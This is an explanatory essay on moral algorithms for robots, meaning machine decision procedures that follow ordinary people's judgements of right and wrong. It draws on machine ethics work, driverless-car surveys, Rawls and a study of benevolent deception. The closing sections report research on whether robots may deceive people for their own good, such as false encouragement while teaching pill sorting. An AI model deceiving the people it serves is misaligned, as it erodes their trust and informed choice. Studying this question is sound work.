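# Moral algorithms for robots: making machine decisions follow ordinary people's judgements of right and wrong

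## What a moral algorithm is

A moral algorithm is a decision procedure that chooses among the available actions partly by how right or wrong they are judged to be. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, posed the case of a robot nurse whose cancer patient begs for more morphine while the doctor who would have to approve the dose is unavailable. The robot can give the drug, refuse it, or stay with the patient and keep trying to reach another doctor. Any of these may go badly, since the patient could suffer for another hour or receive a dose that nobody has checked. An instruction such as "look after the patient" does not settle the choice, because all three options could fit it. People who hear the case will often have a view, and one proposal is to program such machines to follow these lay judgements, meaning those of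 ordinary members of society rather than ethicists or engineers.

The word "robot" has a broad sense in this literature. Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, applies it to any physically embodied machine that performs complex tasks, meaning tasks that involve weighing several options, without direct human intervention. This includes driverless cars and some missile systems. Moor (2009), in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, also counts software agents as robots. The relevant feature is that the machine selects an action without a person telling it which. A program that allocates hospital beds makes the same sort of choice as a machine with arms, so Moor's wider usage is more convenient.

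A machine can have moral effects without having a moral algorithm. Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent has good or bad consequences for people, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or security designed into it. For example, a cash machine checks the balance and caps the daily withdrawal, and a warning device alerts a pilot when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent processes moral information about many kinds of situation, works out what to do, and can find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent does this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something), as a normal adult human does. Moor thought research should aim for explicit agents. He thought that full agents might never exist, and that to aim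 only for implicit ones is "to be content with too little".

Explicit and full agents have a moral algorithm, and impact agents as such do not. Implicit agents are harder to classify. The cash machine never compares its options by their moral standing, because its designers did the moral thinking and built in a fixed response. But *Have a break from making decisions, have a MARS* (2021) describes how designers can also run a moral reasoning system beforehand and build its results into a machine as rules. If those rules attach a moral status to each option, and the machine consults that status when it chooses, it seems fair to say that it has a crude moral algorithm. The definition requires less than Moor did in one respect, since a machine that predicts what people would say about each option need not contain any ethical principles.

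### Where the term comes from

The phrase "moral algorithms" in this sense goes back at least to Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), *Autonomous Vehicles Need Experimental Ethics*, a paper on what self-driving cars should do when some harm is unavoidable. The idea is slightly older. Goodall (2014) wrote of "ethical crashing algorithms" in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*.

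Bonnefon and colleagues wanted moral algorithms to be consistent, to cause no public outrage and not to discourage buyers, and they warned that these objectives might be incompatible. If most people think that a car should swerve and kill one passer-by to save several pedestrians, a rule of minimising deaths fits their view. But the same rule would kill the car's owner if the car could save the pedestrians only by hitting a wall, and that may well discourage buyers. Exempting the owner would solve that problem, but the algorithm would then be inconsistent, because it would minimise deaths in the first case and not in the second.

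Their surveys found signs of this clash. In one, 310 people divided 100 points among three algorithms for a car in such a situation, which would always stay on course, always swerve, or pick at random. Among participants who read a version in which swerving would kill the passenger, the always-swerve algorithm got more points when they thought of other people riding in the car than when they thought of buying it themselves. The result is suggestive rather than firm, because the participants came from an online task platform and earned 25 cents each, and the stories left no doubt about who would die.

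The objective of avoiding outrage tied the algorithm to public opinion, because Bonnefon and colleagues equated it with adopting algorithms that align with human moral attitudes. But they wrote that survey data would "inform" moral algorithms, "not dictate them". The proposal that a robot's choices should follow ordinary people's judgements is therefore stronger than the one they made when they introduced the term, and it needs its own defence.

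In an interview that Brown University published (2014), Malle declined to call his own project an "algorithm" because the word suggests one mathematical formula that captures everything. He expected a network of processes for perception, norms, learning, decision-making and communication. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) says that prescriptions of good behaviour are enough for people, but that machines need algorithms, which have to specify every scenario in which an ethical decision can arise. By that standard, nobody could write a moral algorithm for a hospital ward. Moor had already answered a similar worry, and his answer seems sufficient. People manage to act ethically without a procedure that picks out exactly the right act in every situation, and computers often produce acceptable answers in fields where no algorithm finds the best one. A moral algorithm can therefore be a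 collection of partial procedures, and one of them can be to hand the decision to a person.

### Permissible, obligatory, wrong, blameworthy

English speakers use "right" and "wrong" for several kinds of moral judgement, and a designer who confuses them will ask people a different question from the one the robot's decision depends on. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the psychological research, separates these judgements by what they are about and when people make them. Norm judgements concern what is permissible, forbidden or required, or what someone should do. They guide action, so people typically make them about an intentional act that has not happened yet. People judge an act morally wrong when it intentionally violates a moral norm, and this judgement depends on the agent's reasons. It is wrong for a father to hurt his daughter, for example, but not if he is pulling sea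 urchin spines out of her foot. Blame is directed at the agent and takes the most information into account, including whether the agent caused the outcome, meant it, had a good reason for it and could have prevented it. People also blame one another for accidents, which they would rarely call morally wrong. A later review, *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), likewise found that the weight people give to an agent's mental states varies between judgements of wrongness, blame and punishment.

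Norm judgements also differ from one another, since an act can be permissible without being what one should do. *Within your rights*, by Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya, describes a study by Dahl and colleagues in which participants read about someone deciding whether to help another person. When helping would demand a lot of the helper and do little good, or when the two people had no relationship, 48% said that the person should not help but that helping would be okay.

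In the morphine case, one person could think that the robot may wait for the doctor but should meanwhile ring another, and that giving the dose without approval would be wrong. The same person could also think that if the patient suffers needlessly, the hospital deserves the blame for leaving nobody on call.

Researchers disagree about how far people distinguish between these verdicts. In an experiment that Malle reports, 65% of one group said it was permissible to switch a runaway train away from several people and onto a track where one person would die. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of a second group should have called the switch wrong, but 49% did. Yet three other studies in the same review found little or no difference between ratings of wrongness, permissibility and blame. Malle suspects this was because those studies asked about acts already done and used graded scales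 for verdicts that people tend to treat as yes-or-no.

Murray and colleagues suspect that the stories are the cause instead. In experiments with 1,438 participants, they used everyday cases, such as an airline passenger who refuses to swap seats so that two newlyweds can sit together. In one experiment, participants using a 100-point scale rated ungenerous acts like this about 8 points from neutral towards wrong, but 13 points from neutral towards permissible. How strongly participants thought that someone had a right to act as they did predicted only permissibility, while judgements of character predicted only wrongness. Since these were graded ratings of completed acts, the result counts against Malle's diagnosis. However, the researchers found no similar gap between "bad" and "permissible" in dilemmas where one person dies to save others. A robot in a home or on a ward will meet far more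 cases like the airline seat than like these dilemmas, so its designers should assume that the wording of a question affects people's moral judgements.

For a robot about to act, the most important verdicts are the forward-looking ones about which options are permissible and which one it should take. Blame is assigned afterwards and may have no proper target. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) compared an autonomous system that ignorantly causes harm with a toaster that catches fire. Perhaps neither is to blame, though the designers might be. But a blameless machine can still hurt people, and they concluded that a complex one must detect possible harmful consequences and choose its actions accordingly.

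### What people judge and what is right

A survey might find that 80% of respondents (an invented figure) think the robot should not give the dose. This finding about opinion does not by itself establish the moral claim that the robot should not give the dose, so whoever programs the robot to follow the survey needs a further reason for doing so. Malle said that a robot should learn the norms of its community, as a newborn child does. In *Modern Moral Psychology* (2025), he and Philip Robbins add that moral judgement exists only against the background of a community's standards. This claim describes how moral judgement works and leaves open whether a given community's standards are good.

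Commonsense morality, the moral standards that most people accept intuitively, differs from a moral theory, which is a systematic account of what makes acts right. Utilitarianism, for example, holds that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall. According to Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, most people would switch a train to save five lives even if one person dies as a result, which is also the utilitarian answer, but their intuitions across a series of such dilemmas do not fit a simple utilitarian calculation. Allen and colleagues note that people react differently if saving the five requires pushing a bystander off a bridge onto the tracks, although the number of deaths is the same.

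A theory can supply a moral algorithm without any survey. Leben, whose book has the subtitle *How to Design a Moral Algorithm*, argues that morality developed to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, and that the best solution is the Maximin rule, which selects the action under which the worst-off person does best. In an invented example, one option leaves two patients with welfare scores of 90 and 40, and another leaves them with 60 and 50. A rule that adds up the scores would select the first option, by 130 to 110. Maximin would select the second, because 50 is higher than 40. The designers of a robot that follows lay judgements would instead ask people which option is right, or predict what people would say. The answers might match either rule, or depend on something the scores leave out, such as which patient asked first.

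### Machine ethics and value alignment

Two fields of research are relevant to this task. One is machine ethics, which, as Allen and colleagues define it, seeks to implement moral decision-making in computers and robots, so that a machine can assess whether its options are ethically acceptable. Much of this work gives the machine explicit moral content. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), for instance, an agent uses default rules to derive moral obligations from the morally relevant facts it observes. An algorithm then derives a "shield", the set of actions that conform to those obligations, and the agent picks an action from that set.

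Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, and one of its main methods is learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a system's outputs, and training shifts the system towards the ones they favoured, so nobody has to write down a moral rule. Leben objects to teaching robots ethics this way because somebody still has to decide what counts as positive or negative feedback, and because human judgements carry biases, such as a preference for familiar people.

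A moral algorithm that follows lay judgements combines ideas from machine ethics and value alignment. The robot checks the moral status of its options in a distinct step, as in machine ethics, and the standard for that check comes from data collected from people, as in value alignment. Ordinary feedback is not suitable as it stands, because someone may prefer one answer to another just for being clearer or more polite, without making a moral judgement.

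### The steps of the task

For the robot nurse, the work runs in this order.

1. The designers decide which of the robot's choices need the procedure at all. Straightening a pillow does not. The morphine request does, because people judge the options differently and neither a fixed default nor the goal of caring for the patient reliably picks an acceptable one.
2. They defend the standard: why ordinary people's verdicts, and not those of experts or a moral theory.
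3. They settle whose act people will judge, since a question about a human nurse may not get the same answer as a question about a robot or its programmers.
4. They collect judgements on a sample of cases, through ratings, pairwise choices or interviews.
5. They build a model that predicts what people would judge about other cases, because no survey covers every patient, drug and hour of the night.
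6. They choose a rule for combining the verdicts where people disagree.
7. They connect the predicted verdict to the robot's choice of action, and fix the conditions under which it defers to a person.
8. They test whether the robot's actions match what people judge.

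## Which decisions are morally relevant and nontrivial

Designers need a general description of a choice before they can pick out the choices that need a moral algorithm. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) provide one in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. In their model, a machine faces a decision situation when it has a finite list of options in a particular context. Each option has factors, which are features that might matter to the choice, and some of these are morally relevant in that context. The machine then goes through three stages.

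1. Evaluation: the machine identifies the morally relevant factors of each option and gives the option a moral standing, such as a score, that allows comparison.
2. Assessment: it sorts the options into moral categories such as permissible, impermissible and obligatory.
3. Decision: it selects a permissible option and carries it out. Efficiency and the machine's own goals can count here, as long as they do not override the moral constraints. If no option is permissible, the machine needs a fallback, such as taking the least objectionable option or asking a person.

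A decision situation is a tuple ⟨A, c, F, f, a⟩, where A is the set of options, c is the context and F is the set of factors. The function f takes an option and a context and returns the morally relevant factors. The function a uses those factors to return the permissible subset of A, and the decision is another function, which selects from this subset.

Baum and Slavkovik illustrate the model with a program that moderates a social media site. Someone has posted the Vietnam War photograph known as "Napalm Girl" with an article on the dangers of chemical weapons, and the program can censor the post or leave it up. The hour of posting and the author's name are factors, but not morally relevant ones. Three other factors get a plus if they count for an option and a minus if they count against it.

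| Factor | Censor the post | Leave it up |
|---|---|---|
| The photo shows a naked child | + | − |
| The photo is in the public domain | neutral | + |
| The photo is a historically relevant document | − | + |

Censorship gets one plus and leaving the post up gets two. If an option needs at least two pluses to be permissible, the program may only leave the post up. If a single minus rules an option out, neither option is permissible. The evaluation is the same in both cases, so somebody has to choose the rule that determines which options are permissible.

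The choice of factors is just as open. When Baum and Slavkovik first describe the case, they mention that the girl in the photograph is still alive and raise her consent and dignity as possible concerns. In the scored version, they list her being alive as a factor but do not count it as relevant, and they do not explain why.

A designer who follows lay judgements can avoid some of these choices by asking people directly whether the program may leave the post up. Their answers go into the assessment stage, whatever factors they considered. Baum and Slavkovik accept that moral judgements can come from individuals or groups, but argue that combining them brings back the moral choices it was supposed to avoid.

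### Moral relevance by lay judgement

On this approach, a decision is morally relevant when somebody thinks that one of the available options is wrong or that the robot morally ought to take it. Thinking that an option is permissible is not enough. Most people would say that a robot may straighten a pillow, and if that counted, every choice would be morally relevant.

Robots might do many things that nobody has yet formed a view about. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, calls the world "open" because new things and events keep turning up that designers could not have anticipated. The definition of moral relevance should therefore cover what people would judge if someone described the case to them. Otherwise, a novel act would be morally irrelevant until somebody objected to it. Under this definition, deciding what is relevant partly depends on predicting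 people's judgements, and those predictions can be wrong.

People may also disagree about whether an action is wrong. Suppose that 45% of respondents (an invented figure) think it wrong for a care robot to tell a daughter that her father has skipped his lunch. The decision is still morally relevant, because the definition requires people to make moral judgements about it, but not to agree. If one objector were enough, though, almost any choice would qualify, so designers need to set a minimum share of objectors. It seems sensible to set it low, because a false alarm uses some computing time or leads to an unnecessary question to a nurse, whereas a missed case lets the robot act without any check in a way that many people think wrong.

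Harms that people overlook are more of a problem. A home robot that fetches a glass of water may also be recording the household. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, point out that misuse of personal data has led to blackmail, stalking and refused mortgages. Respondents who read only that "the robot fetches a glass of water" will see nothing to judge, so someone with technical knowledge has to write a description that includes the foreseeable consequences. Even then, informed respondents might see nothing wrong with a harmful practice. The decision would not be morally relevant by this definition, and better survey questions would not fix that.

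### Etiquette and the moral/conventional distinction

People also call bad manners "wrong", such as interrupting a conversation. Whether a robot's bad manners are a moral matter depends on how people separate moral rules from conventional ones, a distinction psychologists have studied since the 1970s.

The best-known account comes from the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues. As *Questioning origins* (2025) summarises it, children as young as three or four can tell moral rules from conventions. They treat moral rules, which concern harm, unfairness and rights, as universal and independent of authority, and conventions as local and dependent on custom or somebody's say-so. *Socio-economic factors related to moral reasoning in childhood and adolescence* gives typical test items. In a moral item, a child forces a classmate to hand over his lunch and eats it in front of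 him, while in a conventional item, a child goes on drawing instead of standing up when an adult enters the classroom. A researcher can then ask whether the act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. On Turiel's account, children should say yes for taking the lunch and no for staying seated.

According to *Psychopaths and blame*, the standard test classes a rule as moral if authorities cannot waive it, if breaking it is especially serious, and if people justify it by the welfare of victims. A rule can meet some of these criteria but not others, so the line between moral rules and other rules is not always clear. Pinching someone hurts, but it is plausibly less wrong than parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour. Boxers can waive their right not to be punched, yet the rule against punching people is clearly moral.

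Recent evidence also conflicts with the classic finding. In *No Fair!* (2026), a study of children's views on fairness, most children said that both moral and conventional breaches would still not be okay if a teacher permitted them. The researchers asked this question in only one of the study's two conditions, so the result needs replicating.

Stich (2018), in *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality*, argues that philosophers and then psychologists failed to distinguish moral judgement from other normative judgement. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, likewise doubts that the moral-conventional distinction tells philosophers much about moral judgement.

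Baum and Slavkovik note that work on moral machines usually understands morality broadly, so that it includes decency and cultural conventions. Robot designers can do the same without waiting for this debate to end, and treat any breach that people call wrong as morally relevant. Turiel's question about authority still matters, because the answer indicates who may change the rule. If people think that greeting visitors is up to the household, the owner should be able to switch the greeting off. If they think that reading a patient's letters aloud is wrong even if the hospital permits it, the robot should have no setting that allows it.

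### Three tests of nontriviality

A robot can face a morally relevant decision and still not need a moral algorithm. A cleaning robot with an arm could throw its brush at a visitor, and people would judge that wrong, but its task would never lead it to do so. A moral algorithm is worth having only for nontrivial decisions, which meet three conditions. These conditions are a reconstruction of what the proposal requires, not an established standard in machine ethics.

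- The difference test: people judge some of the options morally better or worse than others.
- The default test: no fixed response, such as always stopping or always refusing, is acceptable every time the decision comes up.
- The goal test: the robot's ordinary task goal does not already pick an acceptable option.

The difference test has to allow for degrees of wrongness. If respondents can answer only "permissible" or "impermissible", a case in which every option is wrong will show no difference between the options and so count as trivial, although it may be the hardest case the robot meets. The moderation example is such a case if a single minus is enough to rule an option out. Designers therefore need to know which options people think are worse than others.

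The default test applies to a kind of decision rather than a single occasion, because on any one occasion some fixed response will happen to be acceptable. Scheutz shows how one default after another can fail. Suppose a robot has a rule to take a certain action in a situation where that action is wrong. Its designers can add a list of forbidden actions for the robot to check, but the robot may then do nothing, which can also be wrong. If they add inaction to the list, every alternative may be forbidden too. They could then let the robot take the action with the highest utility, meaning the one that scores best on the robot's own measure, but this measure may not reflect how serious each wrong is. Scheutz concludes that simple fixes are not enough. Some decisions are trivial, though, because doing nothing is always acceptable and a list of forbidden actions is therefore enough.

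Another of Scheutz's examples illustrates the goal test. A robot finds a severely wounded person and can either carry them to hospital or call for help and wait. If the robot counts energy use against an action, a large enough penalty will make it wait. Scheutz finds it intuitive that no energy penalty should stop the robot from helping directly, so the ordinary way of choosing actions selects the wrong one here.

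Without the three tests, machines that make no moral choices could seem to satisfy the proposal. A thermostat's choices agree perfectly with lay judgements, because nobody thinks it wrong to turn the heating on at 18 degrees. A robot standing idle in a cupboard does nothing that people condemn, as long as nobody needs its help. Neither machine takes anyone's judgement into account, but comparing its behaviour with people's verdicts would not reveal this. Including easy cases when evaluating a real robot would inflate its results in the same way.

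Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that inaction is not enough to make a machine moral. He imagines a driverless bus carrying twenty schoolchildren, which has less than a second to choose between going over a 400-metre bluff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car full of elderly people. If the algorithm takes too long, the bus goes over the bluff, which Fox considers the worst outcome. He argues that nobody should call a machine moral if it deliberates for so long that it almost always does nothing.

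### LADYBIRD, the vacuum cleaner that spares insects

LADYBIRD, a design for a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids killing ladybirds and some other small animals, is a borderline case. Bendel (2017), in *LADYBIRD*, sets out its decision tree. While vacuuming, the robot checks whether something is in its path. If so, it checks whether the thing is an animal and, if it is, how large it is. A cat is too large to fit through the suction equipment, but a ladybird would fit, so the robot should stop for it and, if necessary, inform the user.

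Numbered notes at the branches of the tree give the moral, economic and safety reasons for each step. To recognise a ladybird, the robot would combine colour sensors, analysis of the spots and image recognition, because a piece of pizza can also be red and spotted.

Bendel reports that many people think one should not hurt or kill animals, especially harmless and useful ones. He cites no survey, but if he is right, people judge it wrong to suck up a ladybird, so the decision whether to do so is morally relevant. It passes the difference test, because few people would object if the robot stopped instead. It also passes the goal test, because a robot that only pursued its task of clearing the floor would suck up the ladybird along with the crumbs.

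But the decision probably fails the default test. It is trivial if stopping is always acceptable. Stopping for every ladybird takes a little time and leaves a patch of carpet dirty, and few people are likely to call that wrong.

Bendel also mentions harder cases. Cockroaches can become an infestation, moths damage clothing, and even beneficial insects sometimes arrive in such numbers that people have to act against them. If a cleaning robot in a hospital kitchen stopped for every cockroach, people might well judge that it was acting wrongly. A robot that had to tell such cases apart would face a nontrivial decision.

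Bendel's design leaves much of this to the customer. Some people use their vacuum cleaner to get rid of spiders, and LADYBIRD can make an exception for spiders, though he admits that this contradicts the animal-friendly approach. In his view, household robots do not need a global ethics, because the owner's morality is what counts at home. This standard differs from lay judgement because it lets one person's view decide.

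### A safety feature or a moral algorithm?

Suppose engineers reduce LADYBIRD to one hard-wired rule that stops the motor whenever the camera detects a ladybird. Formosa and Ryan discuss a similar device in *Making Moral Machines*, a kettle with a circuit-breaker that cuts the power if the kettle draws too much current. They class the kettle as one of Moor's implicit ethical agents, although they accept that the line between implicit and explicit agents is unclear in marginal cases.

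Bendel calls LADYBIRD a simple moral machine. He thinks it becomes one, in a certain sense, because the tree makes moral considerations explicit. But those considerations are in the notes, and the motor would stop even without them. The notes help developers justify the design and could also appear in the user's manual.

Now suppose the engineers instead store a table that marks sucking up a ladybird as wrong and stopping as permissible, and the robot avoids whatever the table marks as wrong. The two robots behave identically in front of a ladybird, but one can tell them apart by changing only the recorded judgements. If people came to think it wrong to kill spiders, updating the table would change what the second robot does. The first robot has no recorded judgements to update, so its engineers would have to write a new rule.

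The second robot therefore has the crude kind of moral algorithm, which looks up built-in verdicts, while the first has only a safety feature for insects. For ladybirds, it hardly matters which robot a household buys. The table would be useful if people's verdicts varied with the species, place and number of insects, because a single stop rule could not match those verdicts.

### Can any decision become a moral one?

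Scheutz's main argument is that any ordinary decision in daily life can turn into a morally charged one, in which every choice, including inaction, could harm someone. A cat might jump onto a stationary robot vacuum cleaner, be frightened when it starts moving, and sprain an ankle jumping off. A delivery robot in a warehouse might stop suddenly to avoid a running worker, who then collides with it. A military transport vehicle might decide not to go back for missing soldiers because it already has wounded people on board. His argument suggests that it is risky to sort a robot's decisions in advance and ignore the trivial ones. Scheutz concludes that, short of a ban on autonomous robots, the only way to minimise harm is to build robots that can detect and resolve morally charged situations as humans do.

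Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that this would require far too many machines to reason morally. Industrial robots can kill people, so they would need moral reasoning. If harm includes the misuse of personal data, televisions, fridges and kettles would need it too.

They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, but its trainers only make sure that it is safe and reliable, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls and estimates from a caller's breathing and speech whether there is a risk of a heart attack. Lives depend on the call, but Corti only advises the human operator, who makes the decision. As for preventing harm, van Wynsberghe and Robbins note that people have always made dangerous technology safer by adding safety features, such as sensors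 on lift doors, or by limiting where it is used, such as keeping chainsaws out of nurseries.

This reply shows that a morally charged setting does not by itself create a need for moral reasoning. The point about kettles is weaker, because Scheutz wrote about robots that make their own decisions, and an ordinary kettle has no options to choose from. Some of his own examples do support his critics, though. A sensor that detected a weight on the lid would have protected the cat without any moral reasoning. But better sensing would not settle what the transport vehicle should do, because going back endangers the wounded and driving on abandons the soldiers.

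Formosa and Ryan take a middle position. They agree that a toaster only has to be safe, but they reject the conclusion that no machine needs to make moral judgements. They describe three kinds of case in which safety is not enough:

- Inaction allows harm. A safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it will not rescue anyone who falls in either.
- The robot has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robotic triage nurse would.
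- Safety conflicts with another value. A robot built only for safety might try to make a patient take medicine that the patient has chosen to refuse.

They add that a machine needs its own moral judgement in these cases only if leaving the decision to a human is impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate. For example, a self-driving car that has to brake in an emergency cannot wait for a human to decide.

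This list is the closest in the literature to the three tests of nontriviality, and the two correspond fairly well. In the river case, doing nothing is not an acceptable default. In the medicine case, aiming to keep the patient safe leads to an option that people may judge wrong. The condition about leaving decisions to humans belongs under the default test, because always asking a person is itself a fixed response. That response is available to Corti on every call but not to a car about to crash.

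Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that designers should keep machines away from nontrivial decisions. Robbins later proposed "envelopment", which means enclosing a machine's environment so that its designers know what it will encounter, as a dishwasher encloses the washing-up. Self-driving cars would need special zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that human drivers, whom they consider more dangerous, would still endanger people outside the zones, and that a car inside a zone could still break down in front of another. Their objection seems right for cars and for robots that work on a ward. For a vacuum cleaner or a robot in a fenced-off factory cell, enclosure or a simple stop rule may well be enough.

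A weaker version of Scheutz's argument still holds. Designers cannot be certain that a decision they classed as trivial will stay trivial, because someone may walk in, fall over or sit on the robot. So a robot that works among people needs a way to detect when the circumstances of a routine choice have changed, even if it then only stops and calls someone.

### "Nontrivial" in computability theory

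"Nontrivial" has a different meaning in computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute. Fox applies the word to traits, where a trait is any collection of programs, such as all the intelligent ones. A trait is nontrivial if some programs have it and others do not. Having exactly ten internal states is a nontrivial trait in this sense, although it has no moral interest.

Fox argues that being moral is also a nontrivial trait. He thinks some programs could be moral, and it is easy to write one that always does the worst thing available. By "nontrivial" he means that some possible programs have the trait and others don't, whereas the three tests concern the options in one kind of decision and how people judge them.

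Fox proves that if a nontrivial trait depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether it has that trait. This does not mean that nobody could ever check a robot that makes nontrivial decisions, though confusing the two senses of "nontrivial" could lead someone to think so.

Fox conjectures that being moral also depends on how fast a program runs, as the bus example suggests. Two programs can give the same outputs at very different speeds, so if he is right, the theorem does not apply to moral machines and the question stays open. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for all programs, so engineers may still be able to establish what one particular robot will do when a patient asks for morphine.

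## Why follow ordinary people, and not experts or a moral theory

Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner note in *A Metaethical Reflection* that people are very far from embracing any single ethical theory, although one of the theories could still be correct. This lack of agreement is one reason to base a robot's decisions on ordinary people's judgements. A company that programmed its care robots to be utilitarian would be taking one side of a dispute that philosophers have not settled. Roboticists cannot settle it either. According to Motherboard's *Will Robots Be Able to Help Us Die*, the Open Roboethics Initiative, a small team of Canadian and Italian researchers, polls the public online on the premise that robotics experts do not always know what a robot should do in hard cases.

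Ordinary people disagree too, so this argument works only if they agree about cases more often than about theories. That seems plausible. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant will both say that a robot nurse must not hide a patient's call button, and most patients would say so without relying on a theory.

The people who live with robots also have a claim to be heard. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, argue that because the public pays for public hospitals, it has some right to have its values represented there. Patients on a ward have a further claim, because they cannot easily get away from the robot that looks after them. Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner recommend that a wider range of people, including people with disabilities, help decide how social robots, which serve as companions, are designed and used.

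There is also a practical reason to follow ordinary people's judgements, which is that people are unlikely to put up with a robot whose behaviour outrages them. Bonnefon and colleagues wanted driverless cars to avoid causing outrage for this reason. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, a review by Cruz, Chen and colleagues of research on deceptive robots, gives this some support. In most of the studies, people who knew that a robot had deceived them trusted it less and were less willing to deal with it again. But people tolerate much behaviour they think slightly wrong, and they may accept a robot that does harm they have not noticed. The risk of outrage is therefore a reason for robots to avoid what most people strongly condemn, but it doesn't determine what they should do in most other cases.

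### Evidence and legitimacy

The view that robots should follow ordinary people's judgement could rest on either of two claims. The evidence claim is that their judgement is a guide to what is right, so an act that most people judge wrong probably is wrong. The legitimacy claim is that following their judgement is a fair way to decide how a robot treats people, whether or not it is correct. A town relies on a similar legitimacy claim when it votes on where to build a clinic. The council should build where the majority chose, even if the losing side was right about the better site.

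Whether designers rely on the evidence claim or the legitimacy claim affects whose judgements a robot should follow. If ethicists turned out to be right about hospital cases more often than the public, the evidence claim would favour following the ethicists, while the legitimacy claim would still favour the public. The choice of respondents also depends on the claim. Anyone who judges well can supply evidence, but legitimacy has to come from the people the robot affects, or from a sample that represents them. A hundred strangers on an online task platform might judge the morphine case sensibly, but they have no standing to decide it for a particular hospital's patients.

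### Rawls on considered judgements

The American philosopher John Rawls developed a version of the evidence claim in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between people's conflicting interests, and took inductive logic, the study of how evidence supports conclusions, as his guide. Logicians can find the rules of good reasoning by examining inferences that sensible people accept, and Rawls thought moral philosophers could examine moral judgements in a similar way. The developers of Delphi, a language model trained on ordinary people's moral judgements, later appealed to his paper.

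Rawls began with the people whose judgements count, whom he called competent moral judges. They need only normal intelligence. They know what an average intelligent person knows about the world, as well as the facts of the case. They are reasonable, which means they look for reasons on both sides, change their minds when the evidence changes and try to allow for their own prejudices. They also have a sympathetic understanding of the interests at stake, through either experience or imagination. Rawls did not require any training in philosophy. He also did not define competence by the verdicts a person reaches, because the method would be circular if only people with the right opinions qualified.

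Even a competent judge can give a hasty or self-interested verdict, so Rawls used only considered judgements. These have to meet several conditions:

- The judge will not suffer for the verdict and does not stand to gain from it.
- The case involves a real conflict of interests, preferably of a kind that is common in ordinary life and not especially difficult.
- The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
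- The judge feels certain of the verdict.
- Competent judges at other times and places have given the same verdict on similar cases.
- The judge reached the verdict without consciously applying an ethical principle.

The next step, which Rawls called explication, is to find principles that fit these judgements. A set of principles succeeds if someone who applied them deliberately and consistently would reach the same verdicts, case by case, as the competent judges reached by intuition. The last condition on the list is there because, if the judges had already been applying a principle, the fit between their verdicts and that principle would prove nothing.

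Rawls's procedure starts from lay judgements, but he did not think that fitting them well was enough to justify the principles. Competent judges should also be able to accept the principles after open discussion, and the principles should help to settle cases on which opinion is divided. He allowed a principle to overrule some considered judgements if people came to think, on reflection, that those judgements were mistaken.

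Rawls's paper only partly supports robot designers who follow ordinary people's judgements. He excluded judgements about hypothetical cases, and nearly all surveys about robots ask about such cases. Respondents who spend 15 minutes on an online form have not heard from everyone concerned, and researchers seldom check whether they feel certain or would give the same answers a month later. The paper does support choosing ordinary people over specialists, because most adults could meet Rawls's standard of competence if they had the facts and enough time.

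### Folk morality and ethics experts

One research project has asked both ordinary people and ethics experts how a robot should behave. Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) wanted to find out how a robot could reconcile the different answers that ethical frameworks give, and they described the project's aims in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (HRI is human-robot interaction). They call the views of average adults "folk morality" and concentrate on deception meant to benefit the person deceived.

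It used two scenarios. In one, somebody plays the board game Connect Four with a child and could let the child win by playing badly on purpose or allowing the child to cheat. In the other, somebody teaches an older adult to sort pills into a container and could offer false encouragement to keep a struggling learner going. The stakes are low in the game but high in the pill sorting, because wrongly sorted pills can kill. The questions described one human dealing with another, but the researchers meant to apply the answers to robots.

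Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, report results from 100 adults recruited online in January 2020 and from 22 of the 30 ethics experts they invited the following month. The ordinary adults said yes or no to deception in each case. The experts said what each of five ethical frameworks would recommend, and could also answer "uncertain". They chose "uncertain" in 22% of their answers on pill sorting and 38% on the game, and the researchers left those answers out.

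The analysis compared the two scenarios under two conditions, and the learner and the child were frustrated in both. In the first, each had made a single mistake. In the second, the learner had got half the pills wrong and the child had lost five games in a row. The researchers used McNemar's test, which leaves out respondents who gave the same answer to both scenarios and checks whether more of the rest leaned one way than chance would explain. A p-value below 0.05 is usually taken to indicate a real difference.

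| Standard | p-value, one mistake | p-value, serious difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Folk morality | 0.0553 | 0.0000 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.2188 | 0.002 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.0625 | 0.0323 |
| Social justice theory | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Ethics of care | 0.03125 | 0.001 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.125 | 0.0078 |

When the learner and the child were in serious difficulty, folk morality and four of the five frameworks were significantly stricter about deceiving the older adult than about deceiving the child. After a single mistake, only the ethics of care, which centres on people's needs and relationships, showed a significant difference.

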